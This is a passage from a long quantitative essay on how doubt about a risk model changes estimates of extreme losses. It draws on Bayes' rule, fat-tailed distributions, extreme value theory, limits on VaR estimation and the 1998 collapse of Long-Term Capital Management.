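The mixture therefore raises the extreme tail and barely changes ordinary days. In *When the uncertainty about the model is higher than the uncertainty in the model*, Armstrong (2014) instead proposes multiplying sigma by about seven to account for a 20-sigma day in the stock market, because the probability of such a day is so tiny that no reasonable adjustment to it could make the day plausible. A commenter on the essay objected that a sigma wide enough for the worst day is wrong for all the others. If the owner's sigma were 7%, for example, the portfolio would lose $5 million or more on nearly a quarter of all days. Armstrong is right that multiplying a minute probability by any sensible factor leaves it minute, but the mixture formula avoids this problem by adding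 a second term, which doesn't shrink with the first.

### Working backwards from a loss

Suppose the five-sigma fall has now happened. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model has failed, which is the failure term's share of the total:

P(not A|X) = P(X|not A)P(not A) / P(X) = 0.00001 / 0.0000103 ≈ 97%

The one-day fall has raised the owner's probability that the model has failed from 1% to 97%. A three-sigma fall would have raised it only to about 7%. The size of the increase depends on how much more likely the fall is if the model has failed than if it holds.

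| One-day fall of at least | Chance if the model is right | Chance if it has failed | Ratio | Chance of failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 0.135% | 1% | 7 | 7% |
| 5 sigma | 0.000029% | 0.1% | 3,500 | 97% |

A five-sigma fall also raises the chance of another the next day. If the model failure persists, that chance is about one in a thousand, nearly 100 times what it was before the first fall. Someone who still believed the original model would consider a second fall as improbable as ever, which is how a bank can come to report supposedly impossible moves "several days in a row".

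The 97% depends on the owner's two guesses, and it doesn't show what went wrong. Whether a failed model is a reason to sell is a separate question that depends on the returns expected afterwards.

### Which way doubt moves an estimate

When P(X|A) is extremely low, practically any value of P(X|not A) will be higher, so doubt about the model raises the estimate. For the same reason, doubt lowers the estimate when an argument makes an event almost certain. Ord and colleagues accept that, for risks in general, a flawed model could overstate the risk as easily as understate it.

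Even symmetric errors in sigma can raise the probability of a rare loss. With the estimated sigma of 1%, the probability of a 5% fall is about 2.9 in 10 million. Suppose the true sigma is equally likely to be 0.9% or 1.1%. The probability is about 0.14 in 10 million with the lower value and 27 in 10 million with the higher one. The average is nearly five times the original estimate, because the probability can fall by at most 2.9 in 10 million but can rise by much more.

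The blogger Scott Alexander gives a more general answer in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That figure is the confidence inside the argument. Confidence outside it must also allow for bugs, confused modellers and staff who mix up the candidates' names. Together, these errors are far more common than one in a billion. If the model is flawed, readers should move back towards what they would have believed without it, which for a two-candidate election is about 50%, rather than assume that the true chance is close to the model's figure and equally likely to be above or below it. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the incumbent's chance of losing is about 0.5%, or five million times the model's figure of one in a billion.

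In a lottery, by contrast, a small chance of model failure doesn't change the odds. If Bob holds one of a billion tickets, his chance of winning is one in a billion even if someone may have rigged the draw, because nothing suggests that they rigged it for Bob. In the formula, P(X|not A) equals P(X|A), so the weights don't affect P(X).

Alexander's most extreme example comes from an online creationist, who calculated that the odds against a living cell forming by chance were 10^4,478,296 to 1 and treated this as the odds in favour of a creator. The creationist assumed that a cell's parts had to come together at random all at once. Even if the arithmetic was right, the odds left out the chance that this assumption was wrong.

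Real election forecasts have been less extreme. Shortly before the 2016 US election, Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* defended a 98–99% chance that Hillary Clinton would win, or about 95% on a more conservative assumption. FiveThirtyEight gave her 60–70%. Clinton lost. A reader who gave the 98% model a 10% chance of failing, and Clinton a 50% chance of losing if it failed, would have put her overall chance of losing at about 7%. After the result, that reader should have raised the chance that the model had failed from 10% to about 74%. The increase is smaller than the one after a five-sigma day because a 2% event is less surprising.

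### The number nobody knows

P(X|not A) is harder to defend than P(not A). Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it should be for the LHC. A critic could object that the alarming result depends on a made-up number.

A commenter on Alexander's essay argued that P(X|not A) might be tiny for black holes. Among the leading theories, only string theory suggested that the LHC could make microscopic black holes, and it also predicts that they evaporate at once. If string theory is wrong, the most likely alternative is a world without such black holes, so its failure makes disaster less likely. This is a good objection, and it shows that P(X|not A) depends on which part of the argument fails, since the danger goes up if only the prediction of evaporation is wrong.

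The table shows how much the portfolio's overall chance of a five-sigma day depends on the guessed chance of such a day if the model fails. The chance of model failure is held at 1%.

| Chance of a five-sigma day if the model has failed | Overall chance | Multiple of the model's figure | Chance of failure after such a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 350 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 97,000 | 36 | 97% |
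| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 780,000 | 4.5 | 78% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2.6 million | 1.3 | 26% |

The factor of 36 rests on a guess, and another reasonable guess could make it 4.5 or 350. But the owner can use the approach that Ord and colleagues took with the LHC and ask what it would take to trust the original figure. For the model's probability to be right to within a factor of two, the chance of a five-sigma day when the model fails would have to be below about 1 in 35,000. That means a one-day fall of 5% would have to happen less than once in about 140 years, even though the model is wrong. An owner who can't defend that belief shouldn't rely on the 2.9 in 10 million, even if they have no better number.

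### Does the formula justify any fear?

Because a flaw is always possible, someone could use the formula to make any imagined disaster look worth preventing. An article in Physics World compares appeals to "unknown unknowns" at the LHC to Chicken Little's fear that the sky was falling. Ord and colleagues respond with the example of dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove will not destroy the world. No plausible mechanism links the two, they argue, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses cancel out. A collider is different because physicists had described specific ways it might cause harm. A leveraged portfolio is also different because it is obvious how a 20% fall would ruin its owner.

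Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, criticises a habit that resembles the formula. People who distrust a model often refuse to assign any probability below some round number, such as one in a million. But if each ticket in a ten-million-ticket lottery had at least that chance of winning, the probabilities would add up to at least ten instead of one. Karnofsky also objects that someone who has no idea whether a donation will save 10^50 lives settles on one in a million, multiplies, and becomes certain that the donation is worth 10^44 lives. Karnofsky would give a model less weight the more uncertain it is, whatever conclusion it supports.

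The mixture formula doesn't require a floor of this kind. The values of P(X|not A) for all the mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to one, so an owner with a 1% doubt about the model has to divide that 1% among everything that might happen if it fails, including mild losses, gains and quiet days. Karnofsky's warning about multiplying still applies when the stakes are astronomical, because a guess at a tiny probability then determines the result, but the portfolio's owner can't lose more than the portfolio and whatever debts come with it.

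### Whether doubt needs a reason

The pseudonymous writer komponisto argued against this sort of caution earlier in 2010, in *Advancing Certainty*. Komponisto argues that a probability of being wrong is a belief like any other and needs evidence. The fact that scientists have been wrong before isn't enough. If people study Kelvin's mistake and stop making it, that mistake no longer counts against them, or counts less. Adding doubt out of general modesty also risks taking seriously a hypothesis that nothing supports.

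Alexander replied that the right comparison is with past scientists who knew about their predecessors' mistakes and planned to avoid them, a group that may have included Kelvin. Some evidence about people's confidence supports him. *Probability and Predictions* (Alexander, 2017) reports that people answering trivia questions are wrong about 20% of the time when they say they are 99% sure, and about 5% of the time when they claim a one-in-a-million chance of error. However, these error rates come from people guessing at trivia and can't simply be transferred to a careful calculation.

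The two writers disagree about how much doubt is right when nobody can point to a fault. The portfolio's owner is in an easier position, because there are specific reasons, such as Goldman Sachs's 25-sigma days, to doubt that a normal distribution describes extreme returns. If anything, a 1% chance that the model is wrong is too low.

Komponisto's argument does help avoid counting the same doubt twice. One commenter on Alexander's essay worried that someone 90% sure of a claim, and 90% sure of their own method, would cut their confidence to 81%, then to 73%, and so on without end. Another replied that someone whose estimate already allows for a faulty method shouldn't adjust it again. If an owner has already averaged over several values of sigma, the model includes part of the doubt, so P(not A) should cover only the rest.

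The argument of Ord and colleagues also applies to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. Their example then gives a probability of 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. This is a tenth of their revised figure but still 100 times the figure in the original report.

### What a second argument adds

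Some chance of error always remains, but Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument reduces it, because both arguments would have to fail. For this reason they praise a 2008 safety analysis of the LHC by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, in which each argument is needed only if the one before it fails. Giddings and Mangano first argue that several physical theories predict that microscopic black holes decay quickly. Even if the black holes didn't decay, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have proved harmless. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

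Suppose the portfolio's owner finds a second model that also gives a five-sigma day a probability of 2.9 in 10 million and also has a 1% chance of failing. If the two models fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If a five-sigma day has a one-in-a-thousand chance when both fail, its overall probability is about 1.3 times the models' figure, compared with 36 times for one model alone.

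Two loss models are rarely that independent, because analysts usually fit both to the same past returns. If the second model fails half the time when the first does, adding it only halves the chance of model failure, to 0.5%, and the overall probability of the loss is still 18 times what the models give. The second model also makes the owner more confident than that reduction justifies.

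## Why past data say little about extreme losses

To use the mixture formula, the owner guessed that the chance of a five-sigma fall, if the normal distribution fails, was one in a thousand. With a fat-tailed distribution, the owner could calculate this chance instead, but someone would still have to choose the distribution and estimate how fat its tail is, using a record with very few extreme losses.

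### The same sigma with a fatter tail

The Student t distribution is a bell-shaped curve with an extra setting, its degrees of freedom. Fewer degrees of freedom mean fatter tails, and with infinitely many the curve is the normal distribution. With three degrees of freedom, and scaled to the same sigma, the probability of a fall of k sigma or more is

P = (1/π) × (arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²))

For k = 5 this gives about 0.0016, or once in two and a half years.

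| One-day fall of at least | Normal: about once in | Student t: about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sigma | 6 days | 11 days |
| 2 sigma | 44 days | 49 days |
| 3 sigma | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 sigma | 14,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 sigma | 5 × 10^20 years | 19 years |
| 25 sigma | 10^135 years | 295 years |

For large k, the formula is close to 0.21/k³, so doubling the size of a fall divides its probability by about eight, however large the fall already is. This is a power law with an exponent, called the tail index, of three. Under the normal distribution, doubling a fall from five sigma to ten divides its probability by nearly 4 × 10^16.

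The two distributions are much harder to tell apart on ordinary days. The Student t produces fewer one-sigma and two-sigma losses than the normal. If the portfolio's returns followed it, an owner with a normal model would see losses beyond the 95% VaR on only 3.3% of days and might conclude that the model was too cautious. Losses beyond the 99% VaR would occur on 1.4% of days, or about 3.4 times a year instead of 2.5.

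Bank supervisors would often miss this difference. *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2017) describes the "traffic light" test in the Basel rules for international banks, which gives a 99% VaR model a green light if losses exceed its estimate on fewer than five of 250 days. A correct model passes 89% of the time. The owner's normal model would pass about 74% of the time, even though it understates the chance of a five-sigma fall by a factor of more than 5,000.

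### Twenty-five sigmas

In August 2007, David Viniar spoke of 25-sigma moves when a Goldman Sachs fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. Several commentators took a 25-sigma day to be a once-in-100,000-years event. Dowd and colleagues showed that under a normal distribution the expected wait is about 10^130 times longer. Under the same distribution, even an eight-sigma loss should happen less than once in the history of the universe. They wrote that investors could believe either that the bank was incredibly unlucky or that it was incompetent.

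In a footnote, they call the defence that real losses have fat tails "true but irrelevant", because the probability is so small that it could be 10^100 times larger and still make no practical difference. That holds for some fat tails but not for the Student t in the table, which makes a 25-sigma day more than 10^132 times as likely as the normal distribution does. Under the Student t, such a day is expected once in 295 years, and events that rare do happen.

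A fat tail alone can't explain "several days in a row". If each day's return is independent of the last, the same Student t produces two consecutive 25-sigma days about once in 22 million years. More plausibly, sigma itself had risen. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) gives the later example of JPMorgan Chase's shares, whose daily sigma was 1.0% before the 2008 crisis and 5.2% during it. A 10% fall is ten sigma by the first figure and less than two by the second.

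After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners called the loss a ten-sigma event. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Nicholas Taleb responds with what he calls Wittgenstein's ruler, the idea that someone who measures a table with an unreliable ruler may learn more about the ruler than the table. Suppose an investor thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that returns followed a Student t distribution rather than a normal one. A ten-sigma day has a probability of about 1 in 10^23 under the normal distribution and 1 in 4,800 under the Student t. After seeing such a day, the investor should, by Bayes' rule, favour the Student t by about 27 billion to one.

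Taleb simplifies by allowing only two possibilities, a normal distribution and a power law. The calculation is decisive against a normal distribution with a fixed sigma, but it doesn't show that the power law is correct. If sigma had quadrupled without anyone noticing, the same fall would be a 2.5-sigma event with a probability of 0.6%, which is 30 times the probability under the Student t.

### A bad fit that was already known

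Evidence that market returns do not follow a normal distribution was available long before 2007. Danielsson and Zhou trace the finding that returns have fat tails to 1963 work by Eugene Fama and Benoit Mandelbrot. Ordinary share data confirm it. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005), in *Maxima and Worst Cases*, list the largest one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index for each year from 1960 to 16 October 1987. In two of those 28 years, the index fell by more than 5% in a day. If the daily standard deviation (sigma) was 1%, the expected number of such falls over the whole period under a normal distribution would be 0.002. If sigma was 0.8%, the index fell by more than five sigma, or 4%, in a day in three of the years.

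By 2007, published data had contradicted the normal distribution as a model of extreme losses for over 40 years. If a bank still used it and was surprised by a large loss, the surprise is evidence that the model fit badly, but little evidence of whether the loss was foreseeable.

The Student t doesn't fit this record well either. With a sigma of 1% and independent days, it would produce a fall of 5% or more in about nine of the 28 years, and the index had such falls far less often than that. They were still far too frequent for a normal distribution, so the normal is easy to reject, but it's hard to know which distribution should replace it.

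### How quickly the tail thins

Much of the research on this question tries to measure the tail index. *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* used every trade in the three main US stock markets in 1994 and 1995. For the 1,000 largest companies, this gave about 40 million price changes, each over a few minutes. The tail index was 2.84 for falls and 3.1 for rises, which would support the Student t with three degrees of freedom. But all 40 million come from the same two years, so they contain no more market crises than two years of daily prices would.

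Later studies found less regularity. The review *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) cites work that puts the index between 2.5 and 4, depending on the share, and other work on assets that don't follow a power law. It concludes that the cubic pattern can't be called a law. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns* considers the stretched exponential as an alternative, whose tail eventually thins faster than any power law. It accepts that daily returns may ultimately have a cubic tail, but warns that this tail might describe only events that recur once a century or less often, in which case no available record could show much of it.

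These disagreements have large consequences for the portfolio. Suppose the owner somehow knows that the true 99% VaR is $2.62 million, the value under the Student t. To estimate the loss that should be exceeded on one day in 100 years (25,000 trading days), the owner can extend the tail as a power law:

100-year loss = 99% VaR × (0.01 / 0.00004)^(1/α)

where α is the tail index. *Time-Varying Tails* (2026) uses a formula of this type, and obtains the average loss beyond the threshold by dividing the result by 1 − 1/α.

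| Tail index | One-day loss exceeded once in 100 years | Average loss when it is exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $24 million | $40 million |
| 3 | $17 million | $25 million |
| 4 | $10 million | $14 million |
| 5 | $8 million | $10 million |

All four rows have the same 99% VaR. An owner with a leverage of five loses all their capital in a 20% fall, which happens about once a century in the first row and much less often in the last two. Danielsson and Zhou estimated the index for thousands of US shares and found an average of 3.31, with estimates for individual shares ranging from 1.71 to 5.78.

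### How much data a tail estimate needs

Under the Student t, a five-sigma fall occurs once every two and a half years on average, but a 12-month record still has a two-in-three chance of containing none, and a four-year record has a one-in-five chance. A modeller whose record contains none could easily conclude that such falls don't happen.

Insurers have the same problem. *Extreme Value Theory as a Risk Management Tool* (Embrechts, Resnick and Samorodnitsky, 1999) gives yearly loss ratios, meaning claims as a percentage of premiums, for earthquake insurance in California. From 1971 to 1993 the highest ratio was 129.8, and the ratio was zero in four of those years. In 1994, the year of the Northridge earthquake, it was 2,272.7.

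Taleb argues more broadly that almost every statistical estimate takes more data to become accurate when tails are fat, because a few huge observations, most of which haven't happened yet, dominate the averages. The usual margin of error for sigma, for example, depends on the fourth moment (the average of returns raised to the fourth power), which isn't finite for a distribution with a tail index of three. The owner's range of 0.84% to 1.24% from 50 days of data therefore isn't valid if returns follow the Student t.

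VaR is easier to estimate because it depends on the position of a few ranked losses and not on the size of those beyond them. Danielsson and Zhou show that historical simulation has a relative standard error of roughly 1/(α√k) in large samples, where α is the tail index and k is the number of losses in the record beyond the VaR. With 1,000 days and a 99% VaR, k is 10, so for a tail index of three the error is about 11%. Even with an error of this size, an estimate at the low end of the normal margin of error would be exceeded on about 1.6% of days instead of 1%.

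They also tested the method on real US share data from 1926 to 2014. They cut the histories into samples of 300, 1,000 or 5,000 days, then repeatedly rebuilt each sample from randomly drawn blocks of days and re-estimated VaR. With 300-day samples, the 99% confidence interval ran on average from 0.65 to 1.49 times the estimate. With 5,000 days, or 20 years, it still ran from 0.84 to 1.20 times the estimate.

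The true VaR of real returns is unknown, so Danielsson and Zhou (2015), in an earlier version of the paper, also simulated returns from known distributions, ten million times for each case. These are their results for a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, with dollar amounts calculated for the $100 million portfolio.

| Length of record | 99% of VaR estimates fall between | For a true VaR of $2.62 million |
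|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 0.65 and 2.16 times the true value | $1.7 million and $5.7 million |
| 10 years | 0.84 and 1.23 times | $2.2 million and $3.2 million |
| 50 years | 0.92 and 1.09 times | $2.4 million and $2.9 million |

The simulation drew every day's return from one unchanging distribution, so its results are close to a best case. They also concern a loss that happens two or three times a year. A five-sigma fall is about six times rarer under the Student t, so observing as many would take roughly six times as much data.

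Expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed VaR, seems a better measure of extreme losses than VaR, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on the size of the very largest losses. Replacing the normal distribution with the Student t raises the portfolio's 99% expected shortfall by about half, to $4.04 million, but its VaR by only about an eighth. At the same probability level and with a tail index of three, the relative standard error of expected shortfall in large samples is twice that of VaR. The Basel Committee moved from 99% VaR to 97.5% expected shortfall, which uses more of the data, but Danielsson and Zhou calculate that the new measure is still estimated less precisely than 99% VaR for any tail index below six.

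The imprecision also gives banks room to understate their risk. If a bank's returns have a tail index of four, the bank can report a VaR at least 5% too low and still have the 89% chance of a green light that the rules intend. This room grows as the tail gets fatter, so a bank that wants to report less risk has a reason to hold assets with fatter tails.

### Six models and the same shares

Besides sampling error, risk estimates can differ because modellers with the same data choose different methods. To measure this disagreement, Danielsson and colleagues estimated the 99% one-day VaR of 439 large US financial companies from 1970 to 2012, using the six methods they considered most common in the industry. Each method used the previous 1,000 days of data. For each company, they divided the highest estimate by the lowest to get a "risk ratio", which would be one if the methods agreed.

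The methods were historical simulation, two moving averages of past volatility, two versions of GARCH (a model in which a large move today raises sigma for tomorrow) and extreme value theory. The ratio averaged 2.26. The table gives the average for the S&P 500 and two companies, followed by the highest daily ratio in several periods.

| Period | S&P 500 | JPMorgan Chase | AIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1974–2012 | 1.76 | 1.88 | 2.15 |
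| Highest in 2001 recession | 2.02 | 2.31 | 2.80 |
| Highest in 1987 crash | 9.52 | 10.38 | 3.72 |
| Highest in 1998 crisis | 4.73 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Highest in 2007–09 recession | 6.74 | 6.90 | 13.89 |

The median company had a ratio of 7.62 on its worst day, and one company's reached 71.43. No method always gave the highest or lowest result, so a user couldn't correct for the disagreement by learning which method to distrust.

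Some of this disagreement arises because the methods react to new data at different speeds. One moving average gives yesterday a weight of 6%, while the other gives each of the 1,000 days a weight of 0.1%. After a ten-sigma day, the first raises its estimate of sigma by a factor of 2.6 and the second by 5%. Their VaR figures then differ by a factor of 2.5, although both assume a normal distribution. In a few cases, the highest VaR figure came from a GARCH model that fitted the data badly. The disagreement is also less closely linked to market conditions than the crisis figures suggest, since the correlation between the S&P 500's risk ratio and the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, was only 0.19.

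Still, the owner has to choose one VaR estimate on the day. A VaR limit might require selling most of the portfolio under one method and none of it under another. The methods' agreement in calm markets doesn't help much with this choice, because methods that disagreed badly then would probably have dropped out of use.

### Extreme value theory

The best statistical response to these problems is extreme value theory, which models only the tail of the distribution. The central limit theorem explains why averages of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution even when the quantities themselves are not normal. Extreme value theory gives a similar result for the largest of many quantities.

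Embrechts, Frey and McNeil explain one version, the block maxima method. The modeller divides the record into equal blocks, such as years, and keeps only the largest daily loss in each. According to the Fisher–Tippett theorem, if these maxima settle into any stable distribution as the blocks get longer (after suitable rescaling), it must have the form

H(x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − m)/s)^(−1/ξ))

Here H(x) is the probability that a block's largest loss is no more than x. The numbers m and s set the location and spread, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law with index 1/ξ. If it is zero, the tail is thin, as with the normal distribution, and if it is negative, losses have a fixed maximum. Nearly all commonly used continuous distributions satisfy the theorem's condition, so the modeller can estimate m, s and ξ without choosing a distribution for daily returns.

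Taking one loss per year wastes data, since a bad year may contain several large falls. The peaks-over-threshold method, which Embrechts, Resnick and Samorodnitsky describe, uses every loss above a chosen level u. If N of the n losses in the record exceed u, then for large u

P(loss > u + x) ≈ (N/n) × (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β is a measure of spread. The first factor comes from counting, and the second extends the tail beyond the data. Choosing u involves a trade-off. A high threshold leaves few losses to work with, and a low one lets in ordinary losses that the formula doesn't describe. The best threshold is, in their words, "difficult (if not impossible) to obtain".

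Embrechts, Frey and McNeil apply the first method to S&P 500 data up to the close on Friday 16 October 1987, when the index fell 5.25%. From the 28 yearly maxima they estimate that ξ is 0.334, which implies a tail index of about three. Under the fitted model, the worst day of the following year has a 2.7% chance of setting a new record, and a one-day fall of at least 6.8% is expected in one year out of 40.

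On the Monday, the index fell by about 20%. The fitted model predicts a fall of that size about once in 970 years. That is far more realistic than the estimate from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, which is once in about 10^86 years. An investor using the fitted model would have concluded that such a day was very unlikely but possible.

However, the standard error of ξ is 0.208, and the estimated frequency of a 20% fall depends heavily on ξ. With m and s held at their estimated values, raising ξ by one standard error makes such a fall a once-in-160-years event, while lowering it by one standard error makes it once in 120,000 years. Two standard errors below the estimate, ξ is negative, and under the model no fall can exceed about 10%. The theorem gives the form of the tail, but 28 observations are too few to estimate its thickness precisely.

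Diebold, Schuermann and Stroughair (1998), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities in the Use of Extreme Value Theory*, judged the enthusiasm for the method "partly appropriate but also partly exaggerated". That seems right. Statisticians can use extreme value theory to estimate losses beyond the worst on record, but the available data leave those estimates very uncertain, as Taleb argued.

### Changing tails and worst-case bounds

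The simplest version of extreme value theory assumes that losses are independent and come from one distribution, but real volatility rises and falls. *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series* (McNeil and Frey, 1999) first uses a GARCH model to estimate current volatility, then applies the theory to returns adjusted for each day's volatility. A 5% fall in a turbulent month then counts as less extreme than the same fall in a quiet one.

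*Time-Varying Tails*, from November 2026, lets the tail index itself change over time. It gives formulas for VaR and expected shortfall at each moment, with margins of error. Its main result on those margins covers moments within the data period. To use the latest estimate for next month, the owner has to assume that the tail won't change abruptly in between.

Other recent work tries to avoid assuming a particular distribution. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) compares two ways of calculating VaR when the model is normal but losses follow a Student t distribution. The first, importance sampling, simulates mainly rare outcomes to get a precise answer with less computing. It converged efficiently on the normal model's VaR, which was too low, and the error grew with fatter tails and higher confidence levels. The second calculates upper and lower bounds from a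 few moments of the distribution, such as its mean and variance. The bounds remained valid under the fat tail, and the distance between them showed how uncertain VaR remained when only those moments were known.

*Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) also uses bounds, applying them to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 2015 to 2022 to limit how likely a one-day loss of 15% or 20% could be. Cantelli's inequality is a standard example of such a bound. For any distribution with a known mean and sigma, the probability of a loss at least k sigma below the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²), which is 1 in 26 for five sigma. This is too loose to plan around. If the daily sigma is about 1%, an owner would have to plan for a 5% fall every 26 days, and would hardly invest at all. The sigma in the formula also still comes from past data.

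One option between a single estimate and a bound this wide is to plan for the worst distribution within some distance of a reference model, a rule closely related to the one Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derived. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, shows that the usual ways of measuring this distance can greatly inflate the estimated risk of extreme losses. The worst-case estimate may grow much faster than the reference model's estimate as the losses get rarer. Deo proposes a set of distributions that avoids this, but constructing it requires an estimate of the tail index, so the shortage of extreme losses is a problem here too.

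### The assumption that the record cannot check

More data would narrow all these estimates if future extremes came from the process that produced the past ones. Some evidence suggests that even past extremes came from more than one process. *Critical Market Crashes* examines the Dow's 14 largest drawdowns of the twentieth century, where a drawdown is an unbroken run of losses. Only three lasted one or two days, and nine lasted four days or more. On most days, one price change barely helps predict the next, so long runs of large losses suggest that falls temporarily become linked during a crash. If so, thousands of ordinary days add little to the evidence from the few crashes. However, 14 cases chosen for their size are weak evidence of a separate process, and changing volatility could explain part of the pattern.

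Danielsson and Zhou found that the standard estimates need about fifty years of daily data before they behave as large-sample theory predicts, but they also note that new instruments and changes in the market make old data less relevant. For the portfolio's owner, fifty years of data would begin in 1976, before many of today's companies existed. Using only the last few years keeps the data relevant but leaves hardly any extreme losses to study.

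Tests can sometimes show that a process changed during the period covered by the data, as JPMorgan Chase's volatility plainly did in 2008, but not that it will stay the same next year. Extreme value theory can extrapolate the tail of a distribution from 5% losses to 20% losses by assuming that both have the same kind of cause, but past returns alone can't reveal a cause that has never affected them.

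## The argument that rare losses come from omitted features

An omitted feature is something that affects real losses but is missing from the model, such as a bank's willingness to keep lending. One explanation of very large losses is that they come mainly from omitted features rather than extreme bad luck. The argument for this explanation has three premises.

1. Modellers fit risk models mostly to ordinary times, because most of the record is ordinary.
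2. Some features barely affect returns in ordinary times, so past returns can't reveal them.
3. In a crisis, those features can dominate returns.
4. A very large loss is therefore more likely to come from outside the model than from the model's own tail.

The conclusion can be false even if all the premises are true, because it also depends on the probability the model assigns to such a loss.

### What calm markets hide

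The usual candidates are crowded positions, liquidity, lenders and official policy.

A position is crowded when many investors hold it and may all want to sell at once. In calm markets, crowding can look like success because each new buyer pushes the price the way earlier buyers hoped. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Arbitrage* (2006), thinks that imitation probably helped the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in this way before ruining it. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) gives a more recent example, using Goldman Sachs data on stock pickers, funds that trade by quantitative rules, and funds that combine many strategies. From the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, there was no day on which all three groups fell by more than 0.8%. By mid-October 2026, there had already been three such days that year. Anyone who estimated correlations from the earlier period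 would have had no such days in their data.

Liquidity is how easily something can be sold without moving its price. A standard VaR calculation multiplies the size of a holding by a possible price change, so the result is the same whether the holding would take a minute or a month to sell.

Lenders matter because hedge funds often borrow against the bonds they buy. The lender advances slightly less than the bonds are worth, and the borrower covers the difference, known as the haircut. MacKenzie puts the usual haircut on US government bonds at about 2%, which lets $2 million of capital support $100 million of bonds. If the lender raises the haircut to 4%, the borrower has to find another $2 million or sell half the bonds, even though their price hasn't changed.

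Governments and central banks can also change the rules. On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on debt in its own currency, which many traders had expected it to repay by printing money. Some had hedged by betting against Russia's foreign-currency bonds, but Russia did not default on those, so the hedge gave less protection than it should have. The Swiss central bank caused a similar surprise in January 2015 when it stopped capping the franc.

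### Long-Term Capital Management

All four features played a part in the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1998. John Meriwether, a well-known bond trader, ran the fund with the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes and former colleagues from the bank Salomon Brothers. It began trading in 1994. After fees, its investors earned about 43% in 1995, 41% in 1996 and slightly under 20% in 1997.

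Most of LTCM's trades were bets that two prices would move closer together. For example, Royal Dutch and Shell were separate companies that shared the income of a single business in a fixed 60:40 ratio, but in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than that ratio implied. LTCM bought Shell shares and sold borrowed Royal Dutch shares. It would profit if the premium shrank, whatever happened to the oil price or the stock market.

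In other trades, LTCM bet that swap spreads would narrow in the United States and Britain. In a swap, one side pays a fixed rate of interest and the other a floating one. The swap spread is the gap between that fixed rate and the yield on a similar government bond. LTCM also sold five-year options on stock indices. Buyers were paying prices that implied an annual volatility of 20% or more for the S&P 500, although its actual volatility had been between 10% and 13% for several years.

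Such price gaps are small, so LTCM borrowed heavily. In one swap trade, it made $35 million on a $5 billion position, a gain of 0.7%. It had committed only $100–125 million of its own capital, so its return on that capital was about 28–35% in eight months or less.

The table shows how the fund's capital changed. The figures come from MacKenzie, from a McGraw Hill textbook case, and from *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, a 1999 report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of senior US officials.

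| Date | LTCM's capital | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 1997 | $6.7 billion | The fund held assets of $126 billion |
| 1 January 1998 | $4.8 billion | It had returned $2.7 billion to investors |
| 31 July 1998 | $4.1 billion | It had lost about 15% since January |
| 31 August 1998 | $2.3 billion | It had lost $1.8 billion in a month |
| Mid-September 1998 | $0.6 billion | Losses had continued |
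| After the rescue | $0.4 billion, plus $3.6 billion from 14 banks | The banks owned 90% of the fund |

LTCM did not shrink its positions when it returned the $2.7 billion, so its leverage rose from about 19 to 26. At the end of August it still had about $125 billion in assets, and its losses had raised its leverage to 54.

### How large the surprise was

LTCM's partners assumed higher volatility and correlations than they had observed. The US swap spread had an observed sigma of about 12 basis points a year (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), but they used 15. Correlations between the fund's different positions were 0.1 or less over five years of data, but they used about 0.3. The resulting model predicted an annual sigma of 14.5% for the fund's value. The actual figure was 11% until 1998, so the model looked cautious.

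An annual sigma of 14.5% is about 4.2% a month. In August 1998 LTCM lost 44% of its capital, or 10.5 monthly sigmas. Under a normal distribution, a month that bad should occur about once every 10^24 years.

During the crisis, the correlations between LTCM's positions jumped to around 0.7. It is tempting to blame the whole loss on this, but the arithmetic doesn't support that. For n positions of equal size, each with sigma s, and with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the sigma of the total is

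s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

MacKenzie lists 13 major positions. With n = 13, raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the total sigma by 43%, from 14.5% a year to about 21%. The August loss would still be a seven-sigma event, so the individual positions must also have moved much further than the model implied. The average US swap spread rose from 41 basis points in June and July to 64 in September, a move of more than three sigma if the annual sigma is 15 basis points.

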